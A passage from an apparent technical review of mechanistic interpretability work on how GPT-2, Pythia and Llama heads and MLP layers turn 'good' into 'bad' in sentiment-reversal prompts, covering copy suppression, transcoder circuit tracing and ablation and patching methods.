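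Nguyen and colleagues did not use the tuned lens. It could help establish when the opposite word becomes predictable, especially in Pythia, where Belrose and colleagues found clear gains over the logit lens. But it cannot replace direct attribution. Each layer has its own translation, so the difference between two readings reflects both what the layer added to the stream and the change in translation. The lens is also trained to match the model's final output, so it can learn to predict what later layers usually do. An early reading of "bad" would then show that the stream contains enough information to predict "bad", but not which component raises its logit.

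### Effects that pass through later layers

Direct attribution measures only what a component writes straight to the output. In the invented model, suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes its (0, 1) only if attention in layer 0 supplies a particular signal. Removing that attention sublayer would then lower $\Delta T$ from −1.5 to −3.0, with 0.5 of the drop coming directly from the sublayer and 1.0 coming through the MLP. Direct attribution measures only the 0.5, which is a third of the sublayer's effect.

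The task with Mary and John is a real example. Direct attribution assigns almost all the credit to attention in layer 9, although the heads there depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Activation patching in TransformerLens showed that layers 7 and 8 move this information to the end of the sentence, a step that direct attribution barely detects.

The same problem affects the contrast between attention and MLP layers in the sentiment task, because the MLP layers rely on what attention brings to the final position. An attention sublayer that brings in "good" might lower $\Delta T$ by 2 directly but also give a later MLP layer the information it needs to raise $\Delta T$ by 3. Direct attribution would count that sublayer as preserving the original sentiment, even though removing it would make the model less likely to change the word.

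## Which heads amplify the change and which suppress it

A layer's attention total can hide heads with opposite effects. Layer 10 of GPT-2 contains one head that clearly raises $\Delta T$ under substitution and two that clearly lower it. Nguyen and colleagues applied direct attribution to all 144 heads and averaged the results over their word pairs. They published the averages as a colour map from −1 to 1, without numerical values for individual heads, so readers can compare the heads' effects by sign and rough size but not exactly.

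### Five heads in GPT-2

Under substitution, L7H5, L9H7 and L10H7 raise $\Delta T$ in both successes and failures, so they are amplifying heads. L10H1 and L10H4 strongly lower it, so they are suppressing heads. Among the amplifying heads, L7H5 contributes most in successes and L10H7 in failures.

To find out where these heads get their information, Nguyen and colleagues plotted their attention weights for the prompt "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is ___". These are the weights from the final "is":

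| Head | Effect on $\Delta T$ | On "Negative" | On "good" | On the start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H5 | raises | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| L9H7 | raises | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| L10H7 | raises | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| L10H1 | lowers | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| L10H4 | lowers | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

L7H5 draws mainly on the target label, while the other four heads draw on the valenced word and very little on the label. Much of the remaining weight falls on the marker at the start of the prompt. Since nothing comes before the marker, its vector is the same in every prompt, so it carries no information about sentiment.

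L7H5 seems to retrieve the most recent label, whether or not it is the target. At the first "is", before "Negative" has appeared, it puts 0.29 of its attention on the colon after "Positive" and 0.09 on "itive", the second half of that label. Retrieving the most recent label fits the attention at both positions, and would favour a positive word in the first sentence and a negative word in the second. One prompt is too little to establish this, but it would explain why GPT-2 has such a head, since text made up of labels and examples is far more common than requests to reverse a sentiment.

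The weights for L10H7 come from a map of a failure case, while those for L9H7, L10H1 and L10H4 come from maps of success cases. Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether each map shows only the prompt above or an average over several prompts. If each map shows only that prompt, this difference does not matter, because attention depends on the prompt and not on which pair of words the researchers compare afterwards. If the maps are averages, the row for L10H7 is not strictly comparable with the others.

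### The same word with opposite effects

L10H7 and L10H4 are in the same layer and both put 0.39 of their attention on "good", yet one raises $\Delta T$ and the other lowers it. The formula for a head's share explains how this is possible. With $a_j$ for the attention weight on position $j$, $x_j$ for the vector the head reads there and $d$ for the logit-difference direction, the share is

$$\langle \mathrm{head}, d\rangle = \sum_j a_j\,\langle x_j W_{OV}, d\rangle$$

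Attention weights are never negative, so they can only set how much each position counts. Whether a position raises or lowers $\Delta T$ depends on the term in angle brackets, which in turn depends on the head's fixed matrix $W_{OV}$. Suppose that full attention to "good" would make L10H7 contribute +2 and L10H4 contribute −2. If both heads gave "good" a weight of 0.39, they would contribute +0.78 and −0.78 from that word, but their attention maps would look the same at that position.

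To tell whether a head amplifies or suppresses the change, we therefore have to examine its $W_{OV}$ as well as its attention map. Wang and colleagues did this for the heads in the task with Mary and John. They took the vector at a name, passed it through a head's matrix and then through the unembedding, and checked whether the name's logit was among the five highest. For the three main heads that copy names, it was in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the two heads that push against the right name, they first reversed the sign of the matrix. The name then reached the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head, so these two heads write nearly the opposite of what they read.

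Nguyen and colleagues do not report such a test for the sentiment heads. The attention and negative scores of L10H1 and L10H4 suggest that they copy "good", but they could instead raise the logits of positive words in general or lower those of negative words. Any of these would reduce the logit difference.

Because "good" comes before the second label, the four heads get the same information from it whether that label is "Negative" or "Positive". The label can only change how strongly they attend to the word. If L9H7's contribution comes from "good", as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, the head makes "bad" more likely relative to "good" whenever it attends to that word, even when the label is "Positive".

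### L10H7 and copy suppression

L10H7 is the head that Wang and colleagues call 10.7, one of the two that work against the right name in their task. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalises a confident prediction that turns out to be wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a more general role, which they describe in three steps:

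1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. L10H7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier occurrence of the word.
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of that word.

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing about the same work, uses the saying "All's fair in love and war" as an example. After "love and", earlier layers favour "love" because it has just appeared. L10H7 lowers the score of "love", so "war" comes out ahead. With the head ablated (its contribution removed), GPT-2 predicted "love and love".

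McDougall and colleagues tested the second and third steps using L10H7's weights. For the second, they gave the head a query that represented a confident prediction of one token and checked which token in GPT-2's vocabulary it would attend to most. For 95.72% of tokens, it was the predicted token itself. For the third, they calculated the head's output if it attended to only one token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most.

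These conditions are idealised because a real query contains much more than one predicted word. McDougall and colleagues therefore also ran the model on web text after removing everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, and for 88.1% in the cases where the head mattered most. They do not claim to explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

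Copy suppression could plausibly explain what L10H7 does in the sentiment task. "Good" followed "This movie is" the first time, so earlier layers are likely to predict it again. L10H7 would then attend to "good" and lower its logit, which would raise $\Delta T$ because "good" is the undesired word. This is an inference, as Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss copy suppression and McDougall and colleagues do not study sentiment changes.

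Two of Nguyen and colleagues' results support the inference that L10H7 suppresses copying. First, L10H7 contributes most in failures. If earlier layers predict "good" more strongly in those cases, L10H7 has more to suppress. Second, earlier in the prompt, L10H7 puts 0.80 of its attention from the second "This" on "movie", which is a likely prediction for the next word because it followed the first "This". "Movie" carries no sentiment in this sentence, so a head that only handled sentiment would not be expected to attend to it, whereas a copy-suppressing head would.

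The pattern is not perfect. At the second "movie", where "is" should be easy to predict, L10H7 puts only 0.05 of its attention on the earlier "is". The other three heads that read "good" also attend to "movie" from the second "This", with weights between 0.16 and 0.23. This suggests that L10H1 and L10H4 may be general copying heads too, and that "preserving the original sentiment" may be a by-product of repeating words.

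Heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output, so L10H7 cannot be reacting to L10H1 or L10H4. If L10H7 suppresses a prediction of "good", that prediction must come from layer 9 or earlier. Nguyen and colleagues do not identify which heads produce it, though some of the negative attention scores in earlier layers could come from those heads.

A head that lowers "good" counts as amplifying under the definition used here, but the amplification is weak because another positive word may become the most likely prediction instead. Nguyen and colleagues place L10H7 in what they call the transformation mechanism. If L10H7 is suppressing copies, it helps that mechanism by lowering a competing word, and it would also help any other word that ought to replace "good". Recording the head's effects on "good" and "bad" separately would help show whether it is suppressing copies. So would a prompt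 with a neutral adjective, such as "This movie is long", because copy suppression should lower "long" in the same way.

Copy suppression also makes the heads' scores depend on each other. Removing an earlier head that copies "good" leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, so its positive contribution also shrinks and the total changes less than expected. McDougall and colleagues measured this in the task with Mary and John by removing the three main heads that copy the right name. L10H7 and L11H10, the other head that works against the right name, accounted for 39% of the resulting compensation in later heads.

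### The same head in factual recall

L10H7 also appears in a task unrelated to names or sentiment. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by ___". The model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its training. As in the sentiment prompts, the second sentence repeats the beginning of the first, which encourages the model to copy the ending. The model favoured the false word in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

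Ortu and colleagues compared the logits of the false and true words for each head. Four heads, L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10, strongly favoured the false word. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true word and accounted for 33% and 37% of the contributions in that direction. All six attended mainly to the false word. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), a replication covering models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, also found that the important heads attend to the false word, whichever word they favour.

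L10H7 and L11H10 helped the model give true answers by suppressing the false word rather than by recalling the true one. They gave the false word the lowest logits of any heads in the network (−1.13 and −1.05), while their logits for the true word were below the average for their layers. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying these heads' attention to the false word by 5 instead raised the share from 4% to about 50%.

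The heads suppressed the word in the prompt whether it was true or false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting the true word in the prompt, so that copying gave the right answer. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should have done little harm. Instead, the share of true answers fell steadily as the researchers increased the heads' attention, dropping below 90% when they multiplied it by 5 and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10.

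Many of their prompts contain the true answer elsewhere in the sentence, as part of the subject's name. With the attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of those prompts, but in only 23% of the prompts without such a hint. In another 45% of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the true nor the false word. Suppressing the copied word let the model give another answer, but other parts of the model had to supply the right one. The same should hold for "good" and "bad", with something other than L10H7 supplying the opposite word.

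The heads that copy seem to vary more from task to task. Wang and colleagues found that the main copying heads for names were L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, and these are three of the four that Ortu and colleagues found for facts. The heads that preserve "good" in the sentiment task, L10H1 and L10H4, are not among them. A possible explanation comes from Campregher and colleagues, who sorted the factual prompts by category and found that the contribution of each important head in GPT-2 depended strongly on the kind of word in the answer and much less on the subject of the sentence. Adjectives may therefore rely on partly different copying heads from names and places, though nobody has compared the heads directly on these tasks.

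L11H10 is also not among the five sentiment heads, despite its large role in factual recall. McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already suppressed it. This effect could reduce L11H10's contribution in the sentiment task, but it can't fully explain the head's absence, because L11H10 contributed slightly more than L10H7 in factual recall.

The results by category also show that averaging can hide a head whose effect depends on the prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 supported the word in the prompt when the answer was a location and the true word when it was a language. Its average over all prompts was only 0.03, so a search based on the average would have missed it. Nguyen and colleagues average over changes from positive to negative and from negative to positive. A head that always favours negative words would amplify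 the first change and suppress the second, so its average could be close to zero. The five named heads are those whose effects remain after this averaging, and others may have strong effects in only one direction.

### Why the signs reverse under negation

A head that raises "good" in both prompts changes from suppressing to amplifying, because "good" becomes the desired word after "not". L10H1 changes in this way, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign that the head directly preserves the original word.

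The other heads can switch roles for the same reason. If L10H7 still lowers "good" after "not", it lowers the word that the model should now produce and becomes a suppressing head. L7H5 may still retrieve "Negative" and favour "bad" over "good", which is now also the wrong preference. Similarly, in Campregher and colleagues' experiment with true statements, the heads that had helped became harmful once the right answer was the word already in the prompt, even though what they did had not changed.

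One can separate the part of the reversal that comes from the measure from the part that comes from the head. Let $h$ be a head's output in the substitution prompt and $h'$ its output in the negation prompt, and let $u_{\text{orig}}$ and $u_{\text{opp}}$ be the unembedding vectors of the original and the opposite word. The head's two scores are

$$S = \langle h,\ u_{\text{opp}} - u_{\text{orig}}\rangle, \qquad N = \langle h',\ u_{\text{orig}} - u_{\text{opp}}\rangle$$

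and their sum is

$$S + N = \langle h - h',\ u_{\text{opp}} - u_{\text{orig}}\rangle$$

If the head writes the same vector in both prompts, $h$ equals $h'$ and the sum is zero, which means that the two scores are exact opposites. A sum other than zero shows how much the head's preference between the two words has changed. These invented heads all have the same score under substitution:

| What happens to the head's output after "not" | $S$ | $N$ | $S + N$ |
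|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| It shrinks by half | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| It reverses direction | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

The sign of the score changes in the first two rows and stays the same in the third. It changes by default for a head that ignores "not", and also for a head that attends less to "good" but writes in the same direction, so a change of sign is not evidence that a head has taken on a new role. Heads whose sign does not change would be the most interesting, because their preference between the two words must have reversed. Nguyen and colleagues write that the effects are "mostly" reversed but do not name the exceptions or report the sums.

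Even a head that is an exception would need another test to show that it responds to negation, because the two prompts also end in different words. A control prompt ending in another word, such as "This movie is very ___", would show whether the head responds to "not" or to any new word in that position.

Whether a head amplifies or suppresses the change depends on the condition, so these labels are best read as describing its effect in a particular task. A more stable description of L10H7 is that it makes the word it attends to less likely, which would hold in both conditions and in the factual task.

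### The corresponding heads in Pythia and Llama

Head numbers don't correspond across models, so Nguyen and colleagues had to search again in Pythia-410M. Under substitution, L13H1 and L13H10 raise $\Delta T$ and L17H9 lowers it. L13H10 carries information from the target label, as L7H5 does in GPT-2, and L13H1 carries information from the valenced word. Their circuit analysis also identifies L15H7 as a second head that carries information from the label. As in GPT-2, some heads with strongly negative scores under substitution have strongly positive scores under negation.

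The evidence for these roles is weaker than for GPT-2 because Nguyen and colleagues do not publish attention maps for Pythia. They describe L17H9 as maintaining the original sentiment, but its score alone does not show that it reads and copies the positive or negative word. It is also unclear whether L13H1 has a counterpart in GPT-2, since it could be making the word it reads less likely, as L10H7 does, or making words of the opposite sentiment more likely. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models but did not explain how it works there.

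For Llama-3.2-1B, Nguyen and colleagues label five heads in a diagram of the circuit: L5H20, L10H22, L11H23, L13H0 and L14H30. They do not discuss these heads individually or give their attention weights, so there is too little information to match any of them with L7H5 or L10H1. They report that the overall division resembles that in the other two models, with attention heads mainly preserving the original word.

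### Middle layers and late layers

According to Nguyen and colleagues, heads in Pythia's middle layers help change the sentiment and heads in later layers work against the change, a pattern they consider similar to GPT-2's. This suggests a simple sequence in which middle layers bring in the label and late layers preserve the original word. The table below compares the heads by the share of the model's layers that come before them.

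| Model | Head | Information it carries | Role under substitution | Layers before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | L7H5 | label | amplifies | 58% |
| GPT-2 | L9H7 | valenced word | amplifies | 75% |
| GPT-2 | L10H7 | valenced word | amplifies | 83% |
| GPT-2 | L10H1, L10H4 | valenced word | suppress | 83% |
| Pythia | L13H10 | label | amplifies | 54% |
| Pythia | L13H1 | valenced word | amplifies | 54% |
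| Pythia | L15H7 | label | part of the transformation circuit | 63% |
| Pythia | L17H9 | original sentiment | suppresses | 71% |

The first half of the sequence is fairly well supported. In both models, the heads that carry the label come a little over halfway through the layers and before the named suppressing heads. The second half is less convincing because L9H7 and L10H7, two late heads in GPT-2, amplify the change, and L10H7 is in the same layer as both suppressing heads. Pythia's L13H1 complicates the sequence in a different way because it brings in the valenced word in the same layer where L13H10 brings in the label.

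Relative depth does not separate amplifying heads from suppressing heads across models either. L17H9 in Pythia, which suppresses the change, is at a shallower relative depth than L9H7 in GPT-2, which amplifies it. The named heads support only the narrower claim that the label reaches the end of the prompt before the strongest suppressing heads act. With so few heads, even this could be partly due to chance.

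If the order does matter, one reason could be that late heads use the label to decide how much to copy. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied such a sequence in GPT-2 small, again with sentences like the one about Mary and John. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that reduces L9H9's attention to the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of one of these heads with vectors along a single line in the residual stream, and could switch L9H9's attention from one name to the other by changing only the vector's length and sign.

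L7H5 could affect L10H1 in a similar way, by changing L10H1's query at the final "is" and so how much attention L10H1 pays to "good". It cannot change what L10H1 picks up from that word. Other routes look less important in the example prompt, because L10H1 puts at most 0.01 of its attention on any position after "Negative". To test this, one could change the second label to "Positive" and see whether L10H1's weight of 0.54 on "good" increases. If it stays the same, L10H1 is copying "good" regardless of the label, and L7H5 must act either directly on the output or through the MLP layers.

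## How heads and MLP layers combine to produce the opposite word

GPT-2's heads bring the label "Negative" and the adjective "good" to the last position of the prompt. Identifying these heads doesn't explain how the model uses those two words to produce "bad", which isn't in the prompt.

The simplest possibility is that the heads' contributions add up. L7H5 could make negative adjectives more likely whatever came before, while L10H7 makes "good" less likely because it has already appeared. "Bad" would then be more likely than "good" even though no component used both the label and the earlier adjective. Alternatively, an MLP layer could respond specifically to "good" together with "Negative". One could test this by changing the second label from "Positive" to "Negative" and measuring how much "bad" gains relative to "good". If the contributions only add up, the gain should be about the same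 whichever adjective is in the first sentence.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report this comparison. Instead, they traced which components feed into which others by replacing each MLP layer with a transcoder, an approximation of the layer that is easier to interpret.

### Transcoders

A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, and a recognisable concept usually involves many neurons at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by training a much wider layer to imitate the original one while using only a few of its units at a time. For an input $x$, the transcoder computes

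$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. For GPT-2 small, each transcoder has 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer it imitates.

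The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The first part penalises any difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's. The second part penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Raising $\lambda_1$ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation less accurate. In one transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M, only about 44 of 32,768 features were active on a typical token. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of its features by hand and found a recognisable pattern in 41.

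They also introduced de-embedding, which shows what a feature responds to without running the model on any text. It takes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in layer 0 of GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

### Tracing backwards from a late feature

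The input to a late feature is a sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so each component's share can be calculated as in direct logit attribution. The only difference is that the late feature's encoder vector $f'_{\text{enc}}$ takes the place of the logit-difference direction. An earlier feature at the same position, with activation $z$ and decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$, contributes

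$$z\,\langle f_{\text{dec}},\, f'_{\text{enc}}\rangle$$

If the earlier feature is at another position and a head carries its output across, the contribution through that head is

$$a\,z\,\langle f_{\text{dec}}\,W_{OV},\, f'_{\text{enc}}\rangle$$

where $a$ is the head's attention weight. For example, L7H5 gives "Negative" a weight of 0.57. If a feature there had an activation of 5 and the dot product were 0.8 (both invented numbers), the feature would add 0.57 × 5 × 0.8 = 2.28 to the input of the late feature.

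Dunefsky and colleagues use these scores to work backwards:

1. Run the model once on a prompt, store its activations and attention weights, and choose a late feature as the target.
2. Score the earlier transcoder features, the earlier heads at each position they read from, and the token embedding.
3. Keep the highest-scoring few and discard the rest.
4. Make each component that remains a new target. For a feature, the new target direction is its encoder vector, suitably scaled. For a head, it is the old direction passed back through $W_{OV}$ and multiplied by the attention weight.
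5. Repeat for a set number of steps or until the path reaches an embedding.
6. Merge the paths into one graph, without counting shared stretches twice.

In the published version, step 3 keeps the components with the highest scores rather than those with the largest absolute scores. The algorithm therefore selects components that activate the target and tends to drop those that inhibit it, so it is poorly suited to finding suppressing heads.

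Dunefsky and colleagues tried the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 has to continue with a later year. They traced features in MLP 10 back through head L9H1 to features in MLP 0 that respond to two-digit numbers. When they set all but a few of the MLP 10 features to zero, the remaining ones recovered most of the model's performance.

### From "Negative" to MLP 9 in GPT-2

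Nguyen and colleagues found a path of the same shape with the contextual prompt. It starts at the token "Negative", where feature 318 of MLP 0 is active. De-embedding shows that this feature responds mainly to negative words. L7H5 carries the information to the final "is", where it strongly influences MLP 8 and MLP 9. MLP 8 also feeds MLP 9, and both layers push the output towards the desired word.

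Feature 318 seems to activate on the label "Negative" just as it does on other negative words, like "bad" and "unfavorable". This would fit the simple additive account, because a nearby negative word could make other negative words more likely without the model representing any instruction to reverse the sentence. If the path works this way, replacing the label with another word that activates feature 318 should have a similar effect.

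Nguyen and colleagues also name a feature for positive sentiment, number 9570, but do not make clear whether it belongs to MLP 0 or MLP 9. The number alone does not settle this, because each layer's transcoder numbers its features separately. The feature is probably the counterpart of feature 318 for prompts where the second label is "Positive" if it belongs to MLP 0, but it could have a quite different role if it belongs to MLP 9.

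De-embedding is also less informative for MLP 9 than for MLP 0, because it measures how strongly a token's own embedding would activate a feature, and the label reaches the last position only through heads. With Dunefsky and colleagues' method, one can instead pass the feature's encoder vector back through L7H5's $W_{OV}$ before comparing it with the embeddings. This more relevant check would show which words activate the feature when L7H5 attends to them.

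How the circuit processes "good" is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues observe that L10H7 contributes information from the adjective, and conclude that the model combines it with the label to generate the new word. But L10H7 comes after MLP 8 and MLP 9, so it can send this information only to MLP 10 and MLP 11 or directly to the output. MLP 9 could instead influence L10H7, because its output can change the head's query and therefore how strongly the head attends to "good".

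If MLP 9 combines the two words, it must get "good" from somewhere else. L9H7 is a plausible source because it reads "good" and GPT-2 runs each layer's attention heads before its MLP. However, L9H7 is missing from Nguyen and colleagues' circuit diagram. The algorithm may be the reason. Dunefsky and colleagues' pseudocode considers only heads in earlier layers than the target, so a trace from MLP 9 that followed it exactly could not find L9H7, whatever its effect. MLP 8 would need an even earlier source, which Nguyen and colleagues do not name.

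The trace is therefore much stronger evidence that the label affects MLP 8 and MLP 9 than that those layers combine "good" with "Negative". The known facts fit a model in which MLP 8 and MLP 9 raise the scores of negative words, L10H7 separately lowers the score of "good", and the two effects combine only in the final sum.

Even the label route may not fully describe these MLP layers, because they also raise $\Delta T$ under negation, where promoting "bad" would lower it. Tracing the negation prompt could show what other inputs they receive.

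### More attention and fewer MLP layers in Pythia and Llama

Nguyen and colleagues had the impression that attention does more of the transformation in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2. The table lists the parts of each circuit on which they based this impression.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early MLP features | 318 in MLP 0 | 22662 in MLP 0, 23153 in MLP 4 | 52650 in MLP 1 |
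| Heads that carry the label | L7H5 | L13H10, L15H7 | not specified |
| Heads that carry the adjective | L10H7 | L13H1 | not specified |
| MLP layers at the last position | MLP 8, MLP 9 | none shown | none shown |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that GPT-2's MLP layers act on the label after it has reached the end of the prompt. In Pythia's diagram, MLP layers process the label only at its original position, and attention heads carry out the remaining steps.

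However, Pythia's MLP layers from layer 16 on raise $\Delta T$ under substitution, so they probably contribute to the change even though the diagram omits them. The pruning in step 3 may have removed them. Suppose the trace keeps five components, and five heads contribute 1.0 each while thirty MLP features contribute 0.3 each. The trace would keep the heads and drop the features, although the features contribute 9 in total and the heads only 5. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many components they kept or how strong the connections were, so we can't tell from the diagrams what share of the change comes from attention in each model.

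The order within a layer also differs between the models. As Dunefsky and colleagues note, Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP layer that can use L13H10's output is MLP 14, and the first that can use L15H7's is MLP 16. This fits the layer at which Pythia's MLP layers start to help, although it could be a coincidence.

The Llama circuit is harder to interpret. Its diagram places the early MLP feature at token 2, before "good" and long before "Negative", so its activation there cannot depend on the second label. The token number is probably a misprint. If it isn't, the trace has picked up the first label, "Positive", and the feature cannot be the counterpart of GPT-2's feature 318.

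### What the trace leaves out

A transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, and its errors may matter for the task. In the experiment with years, even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP 10. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding error nodes to the graph to account for the transcoder's error and the paths the search discarded. Nguyen and colleagues include no error nodes in their diagrams and do not report how accurately the transcoders reproduce MLP 8 and MLP 9 on the sentiment prompts.

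They also do not test whether the path is sufficient by itself, a test that Wang and colleagues ran on their circuit for the task with Mary and John. A high score shows that the path carries a lot of the signal in one run, but other paths might carry enough to produce the same answer.

High scores in the first layer need careful interpretation. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) developed a related method for tracing credit back through GPT-2 and Pythia models, and found that components in layer 0 received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained the task. In GPT-2 small, they compared sentences like the one about Mary and John with matched controls that did not call for the same answer. The components known to matter in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the trace 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls, while those in layer 0 appeared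 about as often. MLP 0's place at the start of the sentiment path is therefore weak evidence by itself. Feature 318 is stronger evidence than a high score for the whole layer because it responds specifically to negative words, but a trace with "Positive" as the second label would still be a useful control.

The trace also treats attention weights as fixed, so it can show that L7H5 moves information from "Negative" but not why L7H5 attends to that word. This restriction is still common. For example, *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, also holds attention weights constant and leaves the problem to future work.

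Some recent studies do examine attention itself, including *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026). The one closest to the sentiment task is by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split the stream at the reading position into features $u_i$ and the stream at the position it attends to into features $v_j$. Apart from bias and error terms, the head's attention score before the softmax is then a sum over pairs:

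$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend to a word. The method does not fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at every other position.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes a French sentence meaning "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" (big). A limited set of heads connected features for "small" to features for "large". When the "opposite" features were weakened on the reading side, the model predicted synonyms of "small" instead. This is good evidence that a request for an opposite can work by changing what heads attend to.

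Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, studied a similar prompt in GPT-2, "The opposite of 'large' is". They retrained the model so that only 0.22% of its attention connections remained active, with almost no loss in prediction accuracy. Five heads then accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. Retraining may have changed how the model computes the answer, so these five heads may not be the most important ones in the original. But the figure for ordinary GPT-2 suggests that a diagram with four or five heads could leave out much of what carries "good" to the last position.

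In the sparse model, features for "opposite" helped determine the keys at "large", which is possible because "opposite" comes before "large". This can't happen in the contextual sentiment prompt, because "Negative" comes after "good" and can affect attention to it only through a later query. In the instructional prompt, "Change the sentiment" comes before "good", so the model could mark "good" as a word to reverse before reaching the second label.

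## Testing the roles by intervening on heads

Direct attribution and the transcoder trace both describe an unaltered run of the model. To find out what GPT-2 would write if L7H5 contributed nothing, or something different, researchers change the head's output and run the rest of the model with that change.

### Removing a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. If $\Delta T$ then falls, the head was needed on that prompt, at least with everything else in place. Zero is not a neutral value, though it is often mistaken for one. As with the logit lens, zeros also remove any vector the head adds to every text, which can cause damage unrelated to sentiment. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and suspected this was the reason.

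Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This keeps whatever the head writes on all of these prompts and removes only the information that varies between them, so the result depends on the choice of prompts. For the task with Mary and John, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept information that helps with the task, such as that one name occurs twice.

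With L7H5, the corresponding mistake would be to average only over prompts whose second label is "Negative". The head reads that label in all of them, so its average output would still contain the label, and the head would wrongly appear unimportant. Averaging across both values of the second label would remove the label information and keep the rest of the output.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report either kind of ablation for the sentiment heads, so we don't know how far $\Delta T$ would fall without L7H5 or rise without L10H1.

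### Exchanging outputs between prompts

Activation patching replaces a head's output on one prompt with its output on another, to test whether the head carries the information that differs between them. For L7H5, one could run GPT-2 on "Positive: This movie is good. Positive: This movie is ___", store the head's output at the last "is", and insert it into the run on the original prompt. If $\Delta T$ fell nearly as much as it does when the label itself changes, L7H5 would carry most of the label information the model uses.

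The reverse patch, from the "Negative" run into the "Positive" run, tests whether the head's output is enough to cause the change. The two directions can give different results when two heads carry the label and either one is enough. Patching one of them in the "Negative" run changes nothing, because the other still carries "Negative", but patching the same head's "Negative" output into the "Positive" run does change the word.

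Patching shows only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above contain "good", so L10H1 might write almost the same vector in each, and patching it would have little effect even if the head plays a part. Testing that head would require changing the adjective in one of the prompts.

Even a well-chosen patch combines all the routes by which a head affects the answer. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates them:

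1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and store the outputs of both runs.
2. Choose a head and a receiver, such as the query of a later head.
3. Run the original prompt again, but give the receiver the input it would have had if the chosen head had written its output from the altered prompt. Keep the other heads in between as they were.
4. Let everything after the receiver run normally and measure the logit difference.

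With this method, they found the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that turn the name-copying heads away from the repeated name.

Path patching could show whether L7H5 changes how strongly L10H1 attends to "good", and how much of L7H5's effect passes through MLP 8 and MLP 9. Wang and colleagues count a route as direct if it avoids other heads, even if it passes through MLP layers. This did little harm in their task, where the model still performed well after the removal of any single MLP layer except the first. In the sentiment task, it would merge the route through MLP 8 and MLP 9 with the route straight to the output, so the method would have to treat each MLP layer as a separate receiver.

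### Scaling what a head reads

Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach. They did not remove or exchange what a head wrote, but multiplied what it read from one chosen token. A head turns the stream at each position $i$ into a value vector $V_i$, and its output is a weighted sum of these vectors, mapped back into the stream. For a chosen position $p$, they replaced the vectors with

$$V'_{i} = \begin{cases}\alpha\, V_{i} & \text{if } i = p\\ V_{i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

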